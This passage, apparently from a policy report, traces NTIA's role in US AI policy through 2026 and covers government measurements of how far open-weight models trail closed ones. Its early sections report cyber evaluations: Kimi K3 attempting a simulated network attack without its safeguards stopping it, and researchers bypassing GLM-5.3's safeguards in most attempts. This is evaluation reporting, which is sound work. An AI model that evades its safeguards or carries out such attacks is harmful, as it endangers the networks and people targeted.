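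By 2026, CAISI was also measuring something close to NTIA's runway. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same ability level.

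In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which makes a similar comparison for cyber tasks alone. The research group Epoch AI also made one, reported in Barry's article *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table includes GLM-5.2, released in June, and GLM-5.3, announced in August, both from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

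| Tester | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | How much earlier closed models reached the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

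These gaps are mostly at or below the low end of the estimates NTIA received in 2024. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap was narrowing. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which included some that were not public.

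The speed of government testing has varied just as much. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" while Commerce's leaders hesitated. CAISI was much faster with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it tested with UK AISI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights.

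The testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Even if they had, users might have been able to bypass them. NIST (2026) noted when announcing the GLM-5.2 results that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

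### What happened when an open model caught up

Cyberattacks were the clearest test of NTIA's approach. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was also very good at this. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

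The delay did not make the safeguards hard to defeat. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

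NTIA was right that a closed model would give warning of what open models would soon be able to do. The warning came only a few months ahead, and much of the benefit came from a company's decision to give defenders access first. An American ban on publishing weights would not have bound Z.ai, which was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. NTIA's other responses, such as making computer systems harder to attack, were still available.

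There are also signs of actual harm. The House committees' report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Citing public reports, it says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence than NTIA had in 2024, but it does not establish the marginal risk, which depends on whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools. NTIA pointed out that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT, a closed system, before OpenAI cut them off.

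### The missing thresholds

CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 report scores and comparisons but do not specify a level of ability at which the government should restrict a model or take other action. It is unclear whether any other US agency has set such a level. Without one, officials who know that the gap has shrunk to four months still have to argue from the beginning about whether a particular model is too dangerous.

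One of the closest equivalents is a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy sorts future models into three tiers by comparing each with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the strongest open model under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the strongest open model must be tested without its external safeguards and approved by an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds.

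Like NTIA's plan, the policy ties the response to tested abilities, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Its lowest tier is also weak because it measures marginal risk against a baseline that moves. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reports that by late November Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. If that model proves to be the most capable open model at cyberattacks, DeepSeek could publish a more dangerous model than before under its standard procedures, simply because a competitor had already done so.

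## Reauthorization and NTIA's part in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

No statute required NTIA to write its two AI reports. The House passed bills to reauthorize the agency in 2024 and 2025, but neither would have given it a lasting AI role. The 2024 bill mentions AI only as a tool for managing radio spectrum, and the 2025 bill doesn't mention it at all. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the open-weight study and directed NTIA to use broadband money to discourage state AI laws.

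### How NTIA runs without reauthorization

Congress last authorized spending for NTIA in a 1992 law, which allowed $17.6 million for fiscal year 1992 and $17.9 million for 1993. Those authorizations have expired, but the sections that create the agency and list its duties do not expire. Congress still funds the agency through appropriations laws. The one President Trump signed in January 2026 provided $51 million for the fiscal year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Law Allocating $51M for NTIA* (2026).

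An authorized sum is a limit Congress sets for itself, and appropriators can provide less. They can also give an agency instructions, as the January law did when it ordered NTIA to brief Congress within 30 days on its plans for the remaining BEAD funds. Reauthorization would mainly affect NTIA's rank, its internal structure and the subjects it must work on.

### The 2024 bill

Latta and Matsui sponsored the first bill, H.R. 4510. It was the main item on the subcommittee's agenda on July 12, 2023, the day the subcommittee also approved Harder's AI accountability bill. The Benton Institute's *House Subcommittee to Consider Bills to Reauthorize NTIA* reports that the bill then authorized $62 million a year, equal to NTIA's 2023 budget. The version that reached the House floor in May 2024 authorized $57 million a year.

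The House passed the NTIA reauthorization bill 374–36 on May 15, 2024, hours after Davidson's budget hearing, as Broadband Breakfast's *House Reauthorizes National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2024) reported. Latta had brought it up under suspension of the rules, a procedure for less controversial bills that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing the Senate.

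The bill would have promoted NTIA's head from assistant secretary to under secretary of commerce. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2024), Latta said the higher rank would help NTIA represent the United States in its work with other agencies and countries. The bill would also have written four offices into law, covering spectrum, policy development and cybersecurity, public safety communications, and international affairs. An administrator would then have needed Congress's consent to abolish any of them, whereas an administrator can reorganize an office that exists only by internal order.

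AI appears twice in the text, both times in section 203. That section would have required NTIA to develop common models and methods to inform decisions about federal radio frequencies, and it listed eight groups of technologies the work should cover. One group includes AI systems that can operate advanced antennas, such as those that steer a signal toward a particular receiver. Another includes AI that enables "dynamic spectrum access," in which devices share frequencies by moving to whichever are free. For example, a phone network might use an AI system to predict when a military radar will be silent and use its frequencies until the radar starts again. This duty would have involved AI, but it was unrelated to audits, model weights or the safety of AI in general.

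A broader clause in Section 101 could have mattered more. It gave NTIA authority to study, report and make recommendations on any government or private policy "relating to communications, information, or the digital economy." Companies that sell hiring software and developers that publish model weights are both part of the digital economy, so NTIA could have cited the clause as the legal basis for another report like those of 2024. The policy and cybersecurity office would have been a natural choice to write it, although its listed duties concerned the internet and communications technologies.

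Some supporters described the bill as doing more for AI than it did. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who managed the debate for her party, said NTIA needed authority to carry out technological advancements in areas such as "spectrum management and artificial intelligence." After the vote, Rodgers said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Statement on House Passage of NTIA Reauthorization* that the bill would help ensure that the United States was "dominating" in fields from spectrum to AI. Only the bill's spectrum provisions and its general authority to conduct studies support these descriptions.

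Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the bill would "blur the lines" between NTIA and NIST, especially on cybersecurity. She described NIST as an unbiased arbiter of measurements and standards. One provision would have had NTIA run a public cybersecurity campaign, which Congress had already assigned to NIST. She also opposed making NTIA's radio laboratory the government's primary spectrum research lab, since NASA and other agencies had their own expertise. Lofgren did not mention AI, but her argument applies to it because NIST was already writing AI risk guidance and housed the AI Safety Institute. A broad AI mandate for NTIA would have created more overlap.

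### The 2025 bill and its silence on AI

Latta introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 2482, on March 31, 2025. The committee approved it on April 8, the House took it up on April 28, and the Senate received it the next day. U.S. Congress' *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the promotion and the $57 million but drops much of the rest of the earlier bill.

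| | H.R. 4510, as the House debated it in 2024 | H.R. 2482, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of NTIA | Under secretary | Under secretary |
| Authorized spending | $57 million a year, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $57 million a year, fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Offices written into law | Spectrum; policy and cybersecurity; public safety; international affairs | Spectrum; international affairs |
| Power to study the "digital economy" | Yes | No |
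| Mentions of AI | Two, both about spectrum technology | None |

The cuts removed every provision Lofgren had singled out. They also removed the two parts of the 2024 bill that would have best supported general AI work, the study power and the policy office.

NTIA could still study AI under a reauthorization that did not mention it. The agency would keep its duty to advise the President on information policy, and H.R. 2482 provides that the bill's changes to reporting requirements do not stop NTIA from producing other reports within its authority. But NTIA would not be required to do AI work, and would have no deadline or reserved funding for it. Each administration could decide whether the agency worked on AI, as had happened since 2023. Harder's bill would have changed this only for a single study.

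In June 2026, two bill trackers, Congress Docket's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Reauthorization Act of 2025* and WTFVote's *NTIA Reauthorization Act of 2025*, still listed the Senate's referral of H.R. 2482 to its Commerce Committee as the latest action. Later that month, Latta told a hearing that NTIA legislation he had worked on "has been signed into law." He may have meant another measure, because NTIA's head testified that day as an assistant secretary, the title H.R. 2482 would replace. It is unclear whether the Senate has acted since. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, Latta will have to reintroduce it.

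### Three views of NTIA's role

Davidson saw NTIA as an adviser and convener on AI, and Matsui stressed that it advises the President. In the 2024 debate, Trahan called it the President's primary adviser on "telecommunications and technology policy," a description broad enough to include AI.

The practical argument for this view is that questions such as who should pay when hiring software discriminates cut across industries, and answering them requires someone to hear from developers, customers and the people affected. NTIA showed in 2023 and 2024 that it could do this without new powers. But it could not make other agencies follow its advice, and its small staff was also distributing tens of billions of dollars in broadband grants.

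Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee by 2026, described a narrower role for NTIA. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *C&T Subcommittee Holds Hearing on NTIA Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling NTIA the President's principal adviser on "telecommunications issues." He listed broadband, federal spectrum, international telecommunications, research and public safety communications, but not AI. Hudson did not argue that NTIA should stay out of AI, so the omission is weaker evidence than an explicit objection would be. H.R. 2482 reflects similar priorities, with its two offices for spectrum and international affairs.

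The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned NTIA to promote open models to businesses and CAISI to do technical evaluations. Giving CAISI the testing makes sense, since it can measure how well a model carries out a cyberattack and NTIA has no comparable program. But a test result does not determine who should be liable for harm or how much risk is acceptable. NTIA's 2024 reports dealt with many such questions, and assigning the tests to CAISI leaves open who should advise on them.

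### NTIA under Trump and Arielle Roth

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The immediate effect on NTIA was small because it had already delivered both reports. But the revocation made it less likely that anyone would follow the reports' advice, because the new administration wanted fewer requirements for AI developers.

The subcommittee held a hearing on everyday uses of AI in communications on June 4, 2025. NTIA had no Senate-confirmed head until the following month, when the Senate confirmed Arielle Roth, a former telecommunications aide to the Republicans on its Commerce Committee. By then, that summer's tax and spending law had directed NTIA to find 500 megahertz of spectrum for commercial use.

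The House version of the same law, passed in May 2025, would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Energy and Commerce Republicans had drafted that section. Senators rewrote it as a condition on broadband money, then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it.

### BEAD money and state AI laws

In December 2025, Trump revived the link between state AI laws and broadband money with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and NTIA to issue a notice by the same deadline making states with such laws ineligible for certain BEAD funds, as far as federal law allowed.

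These funds were left over after states had paid to build internet connections. A lot was left because NTIA had made states rerun their bidding in 2025 under rules more favorable to satellite and wireless companies. In her testimony for June 30, 2026, *Written Statement of Arielle Roth*, Roth (2026) put the savings at more than $21 billion.

Suppose NTIA had set aside $600 million for a state and the new bids would connect every eligible home for $350 million. The state could still build those connections regardless of its AI laws. But if Commerce listed one of those laws as onerous, the state could lose its chance at the other $250 million, which it might have hoped to spend on training or further network improvements. The legislature would then have to decide whether keeping the law was worth risking that money.

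The order required Commerce's list to include laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in ways that violate the Constitution. In March 2024, NTIA had recommended more disclosure by AI companies. Depending on how Commerce reads the order, a state that enacted similar recommendations could lose broadband money under an NTIA notice.

The administration argued that differing state rules would hold back AI companies and the applications that depend on fast networks. A state could reply that Congress created BEAD in 2021 to expand internet access and attached no condition about AI. The order's drafters expected legal constraints, since they included the limit "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." A condition based on state AI laws is also open to a criticism Republicans had already made of BEAD. In 2024 the committee's leaders suspected Davidson of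 judging state plans by standards Congress had not authorized, and Roth's testimony criticized the "extralegal social mandates" she said the program had carried at the start of the administration.

The order's deadline fell in March 2026, but states were still waiting for much of the money that summer. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion was delayed and that Roth promised new guidance "this summer." *NTIA Focused on Making New BEAD Round as Accurate as possible* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in mid-October NTIA was preparing a new BEAD round and waiting for updated FCC coverage maps. It is unclear whether NTIA has denied money to any state because of an AI law.

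### The June 2026 hearing

Roth was the only witness when the subcommittee reviewed NTIA's work on June 30, 2026. Her written statement presented AI mainly as part of communications technology and did not mention state AI laws or NTIA's two 2024 reports. NTIA planned to offer the remaining $53 million in a wireless supply chain fund for work on an "AI-native 6G stack," meaning equipment and software for next-generation mobile networks with AI built into how they run. She hoped the results would influence international technical standards, which she did not want authoritarian governments to shape.

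Roth also described a meeting NTIA had held on March 10 under the AI Action Plan. About 100 participants discussed the supply problems facing American companies that want to build advanced robots, and NTIA was planning another meeting on drones. The agency was still bringing people together to discuss AI, but its focus had moved from the risks of AI systems to the industries that make and use them. Roth gave much more space to children's screen time in schools than to any of this.

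Her approach is closer to what Kat Cammack asked Davidson about in May 2023, the use of AI in communications networks, and it fits NTIA's engineering expertise better. The drawback is that NTIA's testimony no longer covered how outsiders should check an AI system or what should happen when it fails.

Roll Call's account of the hearing led with members' questions about the delayed broadband money. The committee's majority published three exchanges from the hearing, on frequencies for Wi-Fi, changes to BEAD, and progress on the spectrum search, but none on AI.

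### Bills that put AI work elsewhere

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in statute. CAISI had existed only by decision of the Commerce Department, so a later secretary could close it or change its purpose. A statute would give its testing work a permanence that neither NTIA reauthorization bill offered for AI policy. Because the Science Committee oversees NIST, which houses CAISI, Energy and Commerce would have less influence over the work than if Congress had assigned it to NTIA.

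Another 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, also places tasks resembling NTIA's earlier AI work outside the agency. One of the bills described in a September Broadband Breakfast article, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, includes outside audits, the main subject of NTIA's first report.
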